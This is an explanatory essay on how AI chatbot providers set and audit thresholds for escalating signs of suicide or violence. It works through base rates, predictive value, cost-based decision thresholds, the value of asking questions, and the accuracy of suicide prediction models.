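# When an AI should escalate: setting and auditing thresholds under uncertain signs of danger

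## What it means for an AI to escalate, and why the decision is hard

People tell AI chatbots about suicidal thoughts, violent plans and medical emergencies, and the companies that run the chatbots must decide in advance how they should respond. Escalation is any step that takes such a case beyond the ordinary conversation, from offering a crisis line number to notifying the police. These cases are a small share of all use, but there are many of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people for every million users.

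Many signs are far less explicit. Suppose a man is using a general-purpose chatbot to write a letter of resignation. He has mentioned that he sleeps badly and owes his sister money, and two days ago he asked how to find a new home for his dog. Now he writes, "After Friday I won't be anybody's problem any more." Friday may be his last day at work, and he may be moving somewhere that doesn't allow dogs, in which case the remark is a wry way of saying he is leaving. He may be in despair but have no intention of harming himself, or he may be planning to kill himself on Friday.

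A clinician would notice the word "problem", because feeling like a burden to others is among the markers of suicide risk listed in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support, and 62.4% said they had turned to AI partly because they did not want to burden or worry another person. Because a similar feeling is so common among people who confide in chatbots, it does little to identify the few in danger. Earlier messages can help, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to interpret an ambiguous request in light of previous distress. Here, though, the question about the dog fits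 a house move as well as a suicide plan.

### The range of responses

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* distinguishes six common types of response. In this man's case, the AI has five options, which can be ordered by how much they intrude on the user.

The mildest response is to ask him whether he is thinking of hurting himself and whether he has a plan. "Question, Persuade, Refer", a crisis method that lay people can learn, begins the same way. The language model itself decides to ask while writing its reply. Asking does not count as escalation because the question stays inside the conversation. It serves mainly to gather information, since a plain answer can make the case more or less alarming before anyone else hears of it.

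The next option is a crisis line, such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. The model can put the number in its reply, or a separate classifier, a program that scores messages for signs of danger, can trigger a banner on the screen. This is a referral, meaning advice that the user can ignore. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that hotline staff sometimes call the police when they judge the danger imminent, which a user who contacts the line may not expect.

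A human handoff passes the conversation, or the decision about it, from the AI to a person. That person may be a counsellor who talks with the user, or a company reviewer the user may never know about. Clinicians call a handoff "warm" when one provider brings the patient directly to the next, and Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. When the handoff is to a company reviewer, a classifier usually selects the case and the reviewer decides what happens to it.

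An alert to a parent or a chosen contact brings in someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version for adults in which the user names the contact beforehand, automated monitoring flags the case, and trained reviewers decide whether to send the alert. If the man had named his sister, to whom he owes money, the alert would go to her.

The most intrusive option is to notify emergency services or the police. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers pass serious cases on for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when the risk to other people is imminent and credible. The company's management is accountable for that threshold. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community of Tumbler Ridge because the company had not alerted the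 police when it banned an account. In early 2026, however, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported self-harm cases to the police or connected such users directly to human support.

The step from the fourth option to the fifth is larger than the others because it involves the state. New York University's Center on Tech Policy bases its proposal on that difference. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, the proposal would give providers discretion over content that is concerning but not clearly illegal, while reports to the government would require human review and a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence. Lawmakers have also tried to require the lower steps by law. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the state's PAUSE Act would require companion chatbots to respond to a first credible crisis expression with a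 warning and a referral to 988, and would attach further consequences to a second.

### Two kinds of escalation

Engineers also use "escalate" to mean passing a decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied language models that predict, for instance, whether a hotel guest will cancel or a lender will approve a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate. The model should escalate when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error would be and how much the person's time costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies the same scheme to content moderation, weighing the cost of human review against the harm from a mistake that nobody catches.

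In those settings, the AI hands over the decision because it doubts its own judgement. With the man and his resignation letter, the reason to escalate is that a person may be in danger. These two reasons can conflict. If the AI cannot tell what he means, its doubt is a good argument for letting a human reviewer look, but also an argument against sending the police. A system with a single "escalate when unsure" rule would fail to distinguish doubt from danger.

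Needless escalations also burden different people. Handing over a hotel booking needlessly wastes a few minutes of an employee's time, while a needless police visit burdens the user. Even a silent review intrudes on the user, because a stranger reads an intimate conversation.

The human who receives an escalation doesn't always know the answer either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the correct answer as the human's own preference, so handing over settles the question, but no definition can remove the uncertainty about Friday. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) had five licensed psychologists mark where risk first appeared in simulated conversations. The psychologists agreed well on whether a conversation contained risk, but less on when it began. Where at least two of them saw risk, they chose the same turn in 61.3% of conversations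 and were more than one turn apart in 25.4%. OpenAI found similarly limited agreement, between 71% and 77%, when it asked clinicians whether a model's response was desirable.

### Four outcomes and the effect of rarity

A decision about any one kind of escalation has four possible outcomes. A true alarm is an escalation when the harm was coming, and a false alarm is an escalation when it was not. A miss is a failure to escalate when the harm was coming, and correct silence is not escalating when there was no danger. These definitions depend on what would have happened without an escalation, which is often impossible to observe. If the man's sister visits on Thursday after an alert and he is alive on Saturday, nobody can be certain whether the alert saved him or he was never in danger.

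Four measures describe how often each outcome occurs:

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the danger is real.
- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the danger is real.

If 100 of 100,000 users are in real danger, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% will find 90 of them. It will also flag 5% of the 99,900 users who are in no danger, which is 4,995 people.

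| | In real danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true alarms | 4,995 false alarms | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 misses | 94,905 correct silences | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 divided by 5,085, or about 1.8%. In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*:

PPV = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

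When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, however good *s* is. Raising sensitivity to 100% would lift the result only to about 2.0%. Raising specificity to 99% would lift it to 8.3%. At 99.9% specificity it would reach 47%, so more than half of the flags would still be false. OpenAI makes the same point using the example of a rare disease: if one person in 10,000 is ill, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

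This is why a good test result can mislead. Areias and colleagues built a system in which a classifier flags possible risk and a reasoning model then tries to filter out metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events. Over whole conversations, it had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%, and 92% of the conversations it flagged contained risk by the psychologists' labels. But about two thirds of the test conversations contained risk. If only one in 1,000 did, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of flagged conversations that contained risk would fall to 0.6%. That figure is probably too low, because the safe conversations in the test grew out of posts about mental health and were harder to clear than an everyday request, such as one for a recipe. On a separate set of single prompts, the system had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 98%, which would give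 a share of 4.2% at the same base rate of one in 1,000.

The base rate is uncertain. OpenAI's 0.15% counts people who show signs, not people who are about to act, and the figure came from an imperfect detector.

A flag with a 1.8% chance of being right is still useful, because the person flagged has about 18 times the average risk. A second check by human reviewers can then remove many of the false alarms. If reviewers recognised 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 81 true and about 250 false alarms would remain, so roughly one in four would be real. This would take 5,085 reviews and add nine misses. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is optimistic when both rely on the same ambiguous sentence.

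### What makes a response proportional

Whether a precision of 1.8% is good enough depends on what happens after the flag. For each flagged person who needs help, about 55 do not. Showing those 55 a crisis number may be acceptable, but sending the police to them is harder to justify.

A response is proportional if it is no more intrusive than the risk justifies and no milder option would do as well. The rubric that Areias and colleagues gave their psychologists resembled the first condition. It defined proper escalation as a clear and proportionate safety response, under-escalation as a response that was incomplete or insufficient for the risk signal, and over-escalation as one that went beyond what the message warranted. A fourth category covered responses that ignored or dismissed the signal.

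An escalation can meet one of the two demands and fail the other. Suppose the man answers the chatbot's question by saying that he does mean to kill himself on Friday. The risk may now justify an emergency call. But if he has also agreed to ring his sister, and she is on her way, a milder option may work just as well, in which case the call fails the second demand. Now suppose instead that he stops replying after his first message. Perhaps only a police visit could reach him, so no milder option would work as well. But the risk indicated by one ambiguous sentence may be far too low to justify sending anyone to his door.

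Accuracy figures cannot settle either demand, because they leave out three quantities. One is what the intervention achieves, since a detector can correctly identify danger and the response can still do nothing. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, an AI had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants, but those suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. The survey relied on recollections collected at a single point in time, so it cannot show that either kind of suggestion had an effect, but it gives reason to doubt that referral to professional or crisis support is automatically more useful.

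Intervention can also do harm, whether the alarm is true or false. One participant in the same survey cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and feared that nobody would watch him if the participant were admitted to hospital. Saltz and Leibowicz add that some people labelled high-risk are no longer in acute distress and may suffer undue harm in the mental health system.

Finally, people react to the escalation policy. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible AI replies to an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Participants were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The researchers also scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff over continued engagement with the AI. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who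 had had them, and +0.07 among people with two or more markers of risk. Participants were ranking replies to a hypothetical message, and their preferences do not show what would keep someone safe. But 21.3% said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional.

Such fears can make a detector catch fewer people without lowering its measured sensitivity. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in real danger from the earlier example learn that the chatbot may report them and stop mentioning how they feel. The detector still flags 90% of the 80 who speak, but that is 72 people instead of 90. Its measured sensitivity is unchanged because its error rate leaves out the 20 who went quiet.

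## Where to set the threshold: the decision theory

An escalation threshold has to account for the probability of danger and for the benefits and drawbacks of escalating. It is easiest to derive for a single action that the AI must take now or not at all.

### One action

Let *p* be the probability that the harm will come if nobody steps in, and *H* the size of that harm. The action averts a fraction *e* of the harm on average, and it costs *c* whether or not the danger was real. (In the earlier formula *c* stood for specificity; from here on it stands for cost.) Doing nothing has an expected loss of *pH*, and acting has an expected loss of *c* + *pH*(1 − *e*). Acting is therefore better whenever

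*p* > *c* / (*eH*)

Suppose a death counts as 1,000 units of harm, a police visit does 50, and such visits avert 40% of the deaths that would otherwise follow. The threshold is 50/400, or 12.5%. If visits averted only 4% of the deaths, the threshold would be 50/40, or 125%, so the police should not go even to someone who is certain to die without help. Severity affects the threshold only through the product *eH*, the harm that the action can prevent. Someone who argues for a police visit because a life is at stake therefore also needs to estimate *e*, the fraction of deaths that visits avert.

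The cost, *c*, includes the user's fear, the staff's time and the disclosures that other people will withhold once they hear about the visit. The fraction averted, *e*, is a net figure, so it falls and may become negative if some visits provoke the harm they were meant to prevent.

Two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a rule of this kind for medical treatment in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it: a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*D*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *D* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For an escalation, *B* is *eH* − *c* and *D* is *c*, so the formula reduces to *c*/(*eH*).

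Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule goes wrong when doctors define the disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, because the event then counts twice, in the probability and in the harm. An escalation policy can make a related error by multiplying the probability of one event by the harm of another. Suppose a classifier gives a 30% probability that the man with the resignation letter is suicidal, and one in 100 people in that state would die without help. His probability of dying without help is then 0.3%, so multiplying 30% by the full harm of a death would overstate the expected harm a hundredfold.

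In machine learning, the corresponding theory is cost-sensitive classification. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommended estimating the probability first and then using the costs to compute the best decision. It can be right to act as if something were true even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also showed how easily a table of costs can become incoherent. One data set on German loans came with a table in which refusing a bad customer cost 0 and refusing a good one cost 1, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Someone setting an escalation threshold would make the same mistake by assigning zero cost to a true alarm because the decision was correct, when the police visit may have been just as frightening as one after a false alarm.

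Many applications assign no loss to correct decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats a missed cyberattack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the usual order of offers. It treats a miss as half as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is two thirds. The formula omits *e*. If responding to a suspected cyberattack carried a loss of 1 whether or not the attack was real, and prevented only a fifth of the loss of 10 from a real attack, the threshold would be 50%.

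*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's rule to include the chance that treatment fails. It also rearranges the rule to show how likely success must be to justify treatment. In the police example, a 10% probability of death would justify the visit only if *e* were above 50%.

### Several responses

The man with the letter could receive a crisis number, a human handoff or a police visit, and the best of these has to beat the others as well as doing nothing. The expected loss of response *i* is

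*L*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *pH*(1 − *e*ᵢ)

Setting the losses of two neighbouring responses equal gives the probability at which the stronger one, *j*, takes over from the milder one, *i*:

*p* = (*c*ⱼ − *c*ᵢ) / [*H*(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ)]

The numerator is the extra cost of the stronger response, and the denominator is the extra harm it prevents. The table applies the formula with *H* = 1,000 and invented values for *c* and *e*; the evidence on their real values comes later. The last two columns use probabilities from the earlier example of 100,000 users, in which 1.8% of flagged users were in real danger, as were about 24.5% of those who remained after human review.

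| Response | Cost *c* | Fraction averted *e* | Takes over at | Expected loss at *p* = 1.8% | Expected loss at *p* = 24.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0 | 0 | – | 18.0 | 245.0 |
| Crisis line | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 17.7 | 240.2 |
| Human handoff | 2 | 0.10 | 2.4% | 18.2 | 222.5 |
| Emergency dispatch | 50 | 0.40 | 16% | 60.8 | 197.0 |

At 1.8% the crisis line has the lowest expected loss, and at 24.5% dispatch does. Dispatch has a lower expected loss than doing nothing from 12.5% upwards, but below 16% a handoff has a lower one still. This illustrates the second demand of proportionality, that an intrusive response must justify its harms by what it adds to the milder one.

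If dispatch averts only 20% of the harm instead of 40%, its threshold rises from 16% to 48%. The threshold triples because a handoff already averts 10%, so the extra harm that dispatch averts falls from 30% to 10%. At a probability of 24.5%, dispatch would then be slightly worse than doing nothing. If it averted less than 14.8% of the harm, it would not be the best response at any probability.

The thresholds also depend on how well the milder responses work. If a handoff averted only 3% of the harm, it would not become better than the crisis line until the probability of danger reached 19%, and calling the police would already be better than both by then. The best policy would go straight from the crisis line to the police at about 13%, so a company with poor counsellors would have a reason to call the police sooner.

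Experts will disagree about *e*, and the threshold should be calculated from the average of their estimates, not by averaging their thresholds. Suppose half of a panel believes that dispatch averts 40% of the harm and the other half believes 20%. Their average estimate is 30%, which gives a threshold of 24%, whereas averaging their thresholds gives 32%. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar effect in a model of choosing whether to cycle or drive to work. The best cutoff for the average cost of getting wet was not the average of the best cutoffs for light and heavy rain.

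### Where the cutoff falls on the evidence

Detectors usually produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies action. Signal detection theory describes that choice. The scores of people in danger overlap with the scores of everyone else, so any cutoff will miss some people in danger, wrongly flag some who are not, or both. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the trade-off with breast cancer. Acting at a 5% probability of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting at 2% might find 95 cancers and wrongly flag 50 women. They add that a decision-maker who has several graded actions available can set two or three thresholds on the same scale.

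The best cutoff depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given score is for a person in danger than for anyone else. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formula. Action is justified when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

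where *b* is the base rate. For an action that is only partly effective, the cost ratio becomes *c*/(*eH* − *c*), since a miss forgoes only what the action would have gained.

If one in 1,000 users is in danger, the thresholds in the table require the evidence to be about 5 times as likely when a user is in danger as when they are not to justify showing a crisis number. The ratio must be 24 for a handoff and 190 for dispatch. If one in 100 users is in danger, these ratios fall to 0.5, 2.4 and 19. Because 0.5 is below 1, the AI should then show the crisis number even when the message is mildly reassuring.

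A cutoff chosen for one population can therefore be wrong for another with a different base rate. Elkan derived the correction, which amounts to multiplying the odds of danger by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Suppose developers train a classifier on conversations of which half are dangerous, and it gives a new message a 90% probability of danger, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one in 1,000 users is in danger, the correction lowers that probability to about 0.9%. According to the table, the message would then warrant a crisis number rather than a police visit.

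The number of people the best policy reaches depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Researchers measure this as *d′*, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. According to Scurich and colleagues, common diagnostic tests typically have a *d′* between 1 and 2. Suppose *d′* is 2, the distributions are bell-shaped with equal width, and 100 of 100,000 users are in danger, as before. The dispatch cutoff would catch about 5 of the 100, along with about 14 people who are in no danger. The handoff cutoff would catch 28 and about 470 others, and the crisis-line cutoff 58 and about 3,500 others. These cutoffs minimise the expected loss, but the dispatch and handoff cutoffs miss most of the people in danger. Lowering the cutoffs would increase the expected loss, so only better evidence would improve the result.

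All of this assumes that a reviewer is free whenever a case needs one. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies what happens when reviewers are scarce, as at Facebook, where about 15,000 of them covered 60 billion posts a month. Under its rule, the system sends a case to review when the loss that review would avoid exceeds the estimated loss from delaying other cases, which depends on how many similar cases are already waiting. The threshold therefore rises and falls with the length of the queue. In the table, adding a loss of 3 from delay to the handoff would raise its threshold from 2.4% to 6.1%.

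Lykouris and Weng also found that reviewers' time is sometimes better spent on cases further from the cutoff. A type of message that looks safe on average but varies widely in risk may deserve review more than a borderline type that varies little. The classifier also learns from reviews, so a system that sends reviewers only alarming messages will learn little about the dangers it misses. Their algorithm therefore reserves some reviewing capacity for cases that would improve later decisions. But their model assumes that a human reviewer discovers the truth, and the psychologists' disagreements about when risk began suggest that this assumption is too optimistic for suicide.

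### Asking before acting

With the man and his letter, the AI can first ask what he means. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers such cases, setting two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result could improve the decision enough to outweigh the test's downsides.

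A direct question about suicide works as a test. Suppose 70% of people in danger would answer yes, 5% of the others would give an answer that sounds like yes, and asking adds 1 unit of loss. For simplicity, assume the only responses are handoff and dispatch, with the values from the table. Asking, and sending the police only after a yes, is better than handing everyone over when *p* is above 1.9%, and better than sending the police to everyone when *p* is below about 37%. The AI should therefore ask anywhere between those values, instead of switching from handoff to dispatch at a single threshold of 16%. At the top of the range, a denial would still leave the probability of danger at nearly 16%, so it would barely justify a handoff instead of dispatch.

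The value of the question is how much it lowers the expected loss. At *p* = 10%, handing off without asking has an expected loss of 92. Asking first reduces that to 76.5, so the question is worth 15.5 units, far more than the loss that asking adds. But if people in danger expect a yes to bring the police, and only 20% of them say yes, the question is worth 2.9 units.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model assigns probabilities to the things a user might want or have, predicts how the user would answer each candidate question, and estimates how good its best decision would be after each answer. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of answering it, and stops when no question is worth that burden. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the method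 matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The stakes in these tests were points, and the burden was the user's time and effort. The formula also leaves out that a suicidal user may experience a question as an accusation or a relief.

Many questions would teach the AI something but aren't worth asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether AI agents can tell which ones are. It values each hidden fact by the loss that not knowing it could cause, and includes control facts that don't change the best plan. For the man with the letter, the name of his new employer would be a control fact, unless the AI needed to know whether he had a new employer. But whether he has made a plan for Friday could change the response.

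### Waiting for more evidence

Conversations continue, so the AI must decide again after every message. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a related problem, in which a small language model working on a task can hand it over to a stronger and more expensive one. As it works, the small model keeps updating *B*ₜ, the probability that its own answer will be correct. If it had to choose between handing over now and finishing alone, it should hand over when *B*ₜ falls below

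τₜ = *q* − γ/*L* + (*T* − *t*)κ/*L*

Here *q* is the probability that the stronger model would be right, so a more reliable model raises the threshold and makes handing over more likely. The cost of the handover is γ and the cost of a wrong answer is *L*, so the term γ/*L* lowers the threshold more when γ is large relative to *L*. The last term is the cost of carrying on for the remaining *T* − *t* steps, each of which costs κ. If the stronger model is always right and further steps cost nothing, the formula becomes 1 − γ/*L*, which is the threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived for handing a decision to a person.

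This simple rule ignores the option of taking one more step and then deciding again. The full rule compares the loss from handing over now with the loss from one more step plus the expected loss from the best decision afterwards. This is an optimal stopping problem. On average, the next step leaves the model's estimate of the danger unchanged, but it may raise or lower the estimate, and the model can respond differently in each case. Waiting can therefore be useful even though nobody can predict which way the evidence will point.

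In Shaikh's simulation, the simple rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first step and 68% in all, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. The full rule handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and used less computation. Its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the task, then rose to 0.75 at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive. Shaikh also tested a version with a constant threshold, but not the full stopping rule, on 257 real programming tasks. It reached about 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than a method that let the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over.

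The formula measures a model's doubt about its own competence, so it cannot set a threshold for danger. The comparison between acting now and acting after one more message still applies, but the direction reverses, and the AI escalates when the probability of danger rises above the threshold. Waiting is also riskier. In the simulation, the penalty for a further step was only 0.2% of the penalty for an error. A user who has taken an overdose may lose consciousness before the next reply, and the man with the letter may close the window. When weighing another question, the AI must include the chance that no later decision will be possible. In a medical emergency, that chance can be reason enough to skip the question.

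Shaikh's main theoretical result concerns calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. At the simple rule's threshold, using estimated beliefs increases the loss by at most *L* times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. Shaikh then added tasks on which the small model failed while showing every sign of success. When 30% of the failing tasks were of this kind, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model asked for help less often. A user who hides a plan behind cheerful messages poses the same problem, and moving the threshold cannot recover information missing from the messages.

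### Doubt about the probability itself

An AI might estimate a 10% probability of danger because it has long experience with similar messages, or because it cannot tell whether the true probability is 1% or 19%. If it must choose once and wants the lowest expected loss, a handoff is best in both cases. The expected loss of every response is linear in *p*, the probability of danger, so only the average value of *p* matters.

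The difference matters once the AI can learn more. Suppose one more message would reveal whether the figure is 1% or 19%. At 1% the AI would give the crisis number, and at 19% it would send for help. This would lower the average expected loss from 92 to 87, so the message is worth about 5 units. If the AI already knows the figure is 10%, a message revealing the figure has no value.

Waiting is more valuable when an action cannot be undone. An AI that gives someone a crisis number can still call the police a minute later, but nobody can undo a police visit. Death is irreversible too, so this is a reason to wait only when the person's next message is likely to arrive before the harm does.

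Doubt about *p* also matters to anyone who plans for the worst case instead of the average. Suppose *p* could lie anywhere between 1% and 30%. A decision-maker who wants the smallest loss in the worst case will plan for 30% and send the police. Another cautious approach is to minimise the largest regret, the gap between the loss suffered and the loss under the best response for the true *p*. The largest regret is about 46 for dispatch, when *p* is 1%, and 42 for a handoff, when it is 30%, so this decision-maker would choose the handoff. A company that wants to "err on the side of caution" must therefore still say which mistake it is trying to avoid.

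### Objections to weighing costs

Many people will be reluctant to put a police visit and a death on one scale. Scurich and colleagues accept that the trade-off is "an inherently subjective value judgment", and they describe how to avoid stating it by fixing one error rate and accepting whatever the other turns out to be. They considered a system that selects low-risk airline passengers for faster screening. If the system could wrongly select at most 10% of passengers who are not low-risk, a moderately accurate score would deny faster screening to about 60% of low-risk passengers. Lowering the limit to 1% would raise that share to about 90%.

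Fixing a rate leaves the comparison implicit. Suppose a company calls the police only when the probability of death is above 50%, and believes that visits avert 40% of deaths. By the rule for one action, it behaves as if a police visit were a fifth as bad as a death. If its managers find that absurd, they have a reason to change the threshold. They may reply that they never meant to compare the two, and consistency alone cannot prove them wrong. *Rational decision making in medicine* defends expected utility by arguing that no rival theory meets all of mathematicians' axioms for rational choice. But one of the usual axioms is that a person can rank any two outcomes, which these managers deny.

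Rough comparisons often suffice. If people can agree only that dispatch counts as a loss of between 20 and 100 units, its threshold in the table lies between 6% and 33%. They can rule it out when the probability of danger is below 6% and support it above 33%, so their disagreement matters only in between. The weights can also be the user's rather than the company's. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Under the rule for one action, a user who fears a police visit three times as much as the company assumed would have a threshold three times as high.

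Rights and consent are harder to handle, because adding up harms and benefits lets a large enough benefit to one person outweigh any intrusion on others. Someone who believes that a competent adult may refuse help will reject this method. Raising *c* does not meet the objection, since a large enough *pH* would still outweigh it. It is better to use rights to rule out some responses first, then weigh only those that remain. However large *pH* is, alerting the man's sister is then an option only if he has agreed to it, for example by naming her beforehand.

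Such limits can raise the expected loss. At a probability of 24.5%, ruling out dispatch raises it from 197 to 222.5 in the table. Someone who defends the limit can accept that increase and still hold that the police should not be sent. Decision theory cannot determine where the limits lie, particularly when the threat is to somebody else, whose safety the user has no right to waive.

The last objection is that very large harms make the rule absurd. A plan to kill a million people would count as a billion units in the table, and the dispatch threshold would fall to about one in six million. The rule would then justify a police visit for almost any joke about a plague. Philosophers call the general problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger gets money by promising an enormous reward, though the promise is almost certainly a lie.

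Part of the answer is that the threshold assumes the other quantities are fixed. A claim to be able to kill a million people is much less credible than a claim to be able to kill one, so *p* tends to fall as *H* rises. Nobody can calibrate a detector at one in six million, because its errors would be far more common than the events it was meant to detect. A policy of reporting every such remark would also flood the police, who could then do little about any of them. Each report would become much less effective, which would raise the threshold again. Long before that point, a human reviewer could look for evidence of skill, materials or a target at a fraction of the cost of a police visit.

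These replies remove the absurd cases, but some uncomfortable ones remain. If a user has the training, has ordered the materials and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, the rule favours calling the police even though the report will almost certainly be a false alarm. A company could avoid this by ignoring every probability below some fixed level, but it would then also ignore a risk it had good evidence for and could have prevented.

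## How accurately clinicians and algorithms predict suicide and violence

An escalation threshold is useful only if someone can estimate the probability of danger. Psychiatrists have tried to estimate this for suicide since at least the 1950s, first with clinical judgement and rating scales and more recently with machine learning programs that search health records for patterns that preceded earlier deaths.

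*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of such programs, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. It included only studies that checked predictions against deaths or hospital treatment, not people's own reports. Thirty-six were cohort studies, which followed a whole group of patients, few of whom later harmed themselves. The other 17 were case-control studies, in which researchers picked people who had already harmed themselves and compared them with people who had not.

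In the cohort studies, the programs had a sensitivity of 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm, with a specificity of 95% for both. In the case-control studies of self-harm, sensitivity was 82% and specificity 91%. Part of the difference probably comes from the comparison groups. Cansel and colleagues (2023), whose study is among the 17, compared patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Telling those groups apart is much easier than predicting which patients in a psychiatric clinic will attempt suicide.

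The cohort figures are therefore the better guide, and they show that the programs missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves. The miss rate depends partly on the choice of cutoff. Where a study reported several cutoffs, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the top 5% of scores. A lower cutoff would have caught more people but raised more false alarms. The studies were also weak, and the reviewers judged only three of the 53 to be at low risk of bias.

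### How one likelihood ratio gives many answers

For a detector that either flags a person or doesn't, the likelihood ratio of a flag is

LR = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

In pooled estimates, people who later harmed themselves were 6.5 to 9.9 times as likely to have been flagged as those who did not. Multiplying the odds of harm before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 10, so a flag multiplies the odds of suicide by 10. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. A flag raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 10:9,999, a probability of 0.1%. Among people who have left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about two in 100 die by suicide within a year. A flag raises their odds from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of 17%. Spittal and colleagues repeated the calculation for six populations.

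| Outcome and population | One-year base rate | Predictive value at LR 10 | Predictive value at LR 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13.2% | 43.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
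| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment | 16% | 65.6% | 90.5% |

Two of the pooled studies show how misleading a predictive value can be on its own. Edgcomb and colleagues (2023) studied children in American emergency departments, and their program had a likelihood ratio of 10.4 and a predictive value of 90.3%. Simon and colleagues (2018) predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, and their program had a likelihood ratio of 11.0 and a predictive value of 0.3%. The flags were about equally informative, but the predictive values differed because nearly half of the children in the first sample had harmed themselves, while very few patients in the second died by suicide.

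Reviews that mix study designs can look far more encouraging for the same reason. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* (Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange, 2024) reviewed 104 studies and found an average predictive value of 41%, ranging from 2% to 100%. *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide* (Schafer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) reported an odds ratio of 99 for machine-learning predictions of suicide attempts, against 1.4 for predictions from psychological and biological theories. An odds ratio compares the odds of the outcome in two groups, such as people with and without a flag. But the theories had to predict later events, while some of the machine-learning models only had to identify people who had already made an attempt.

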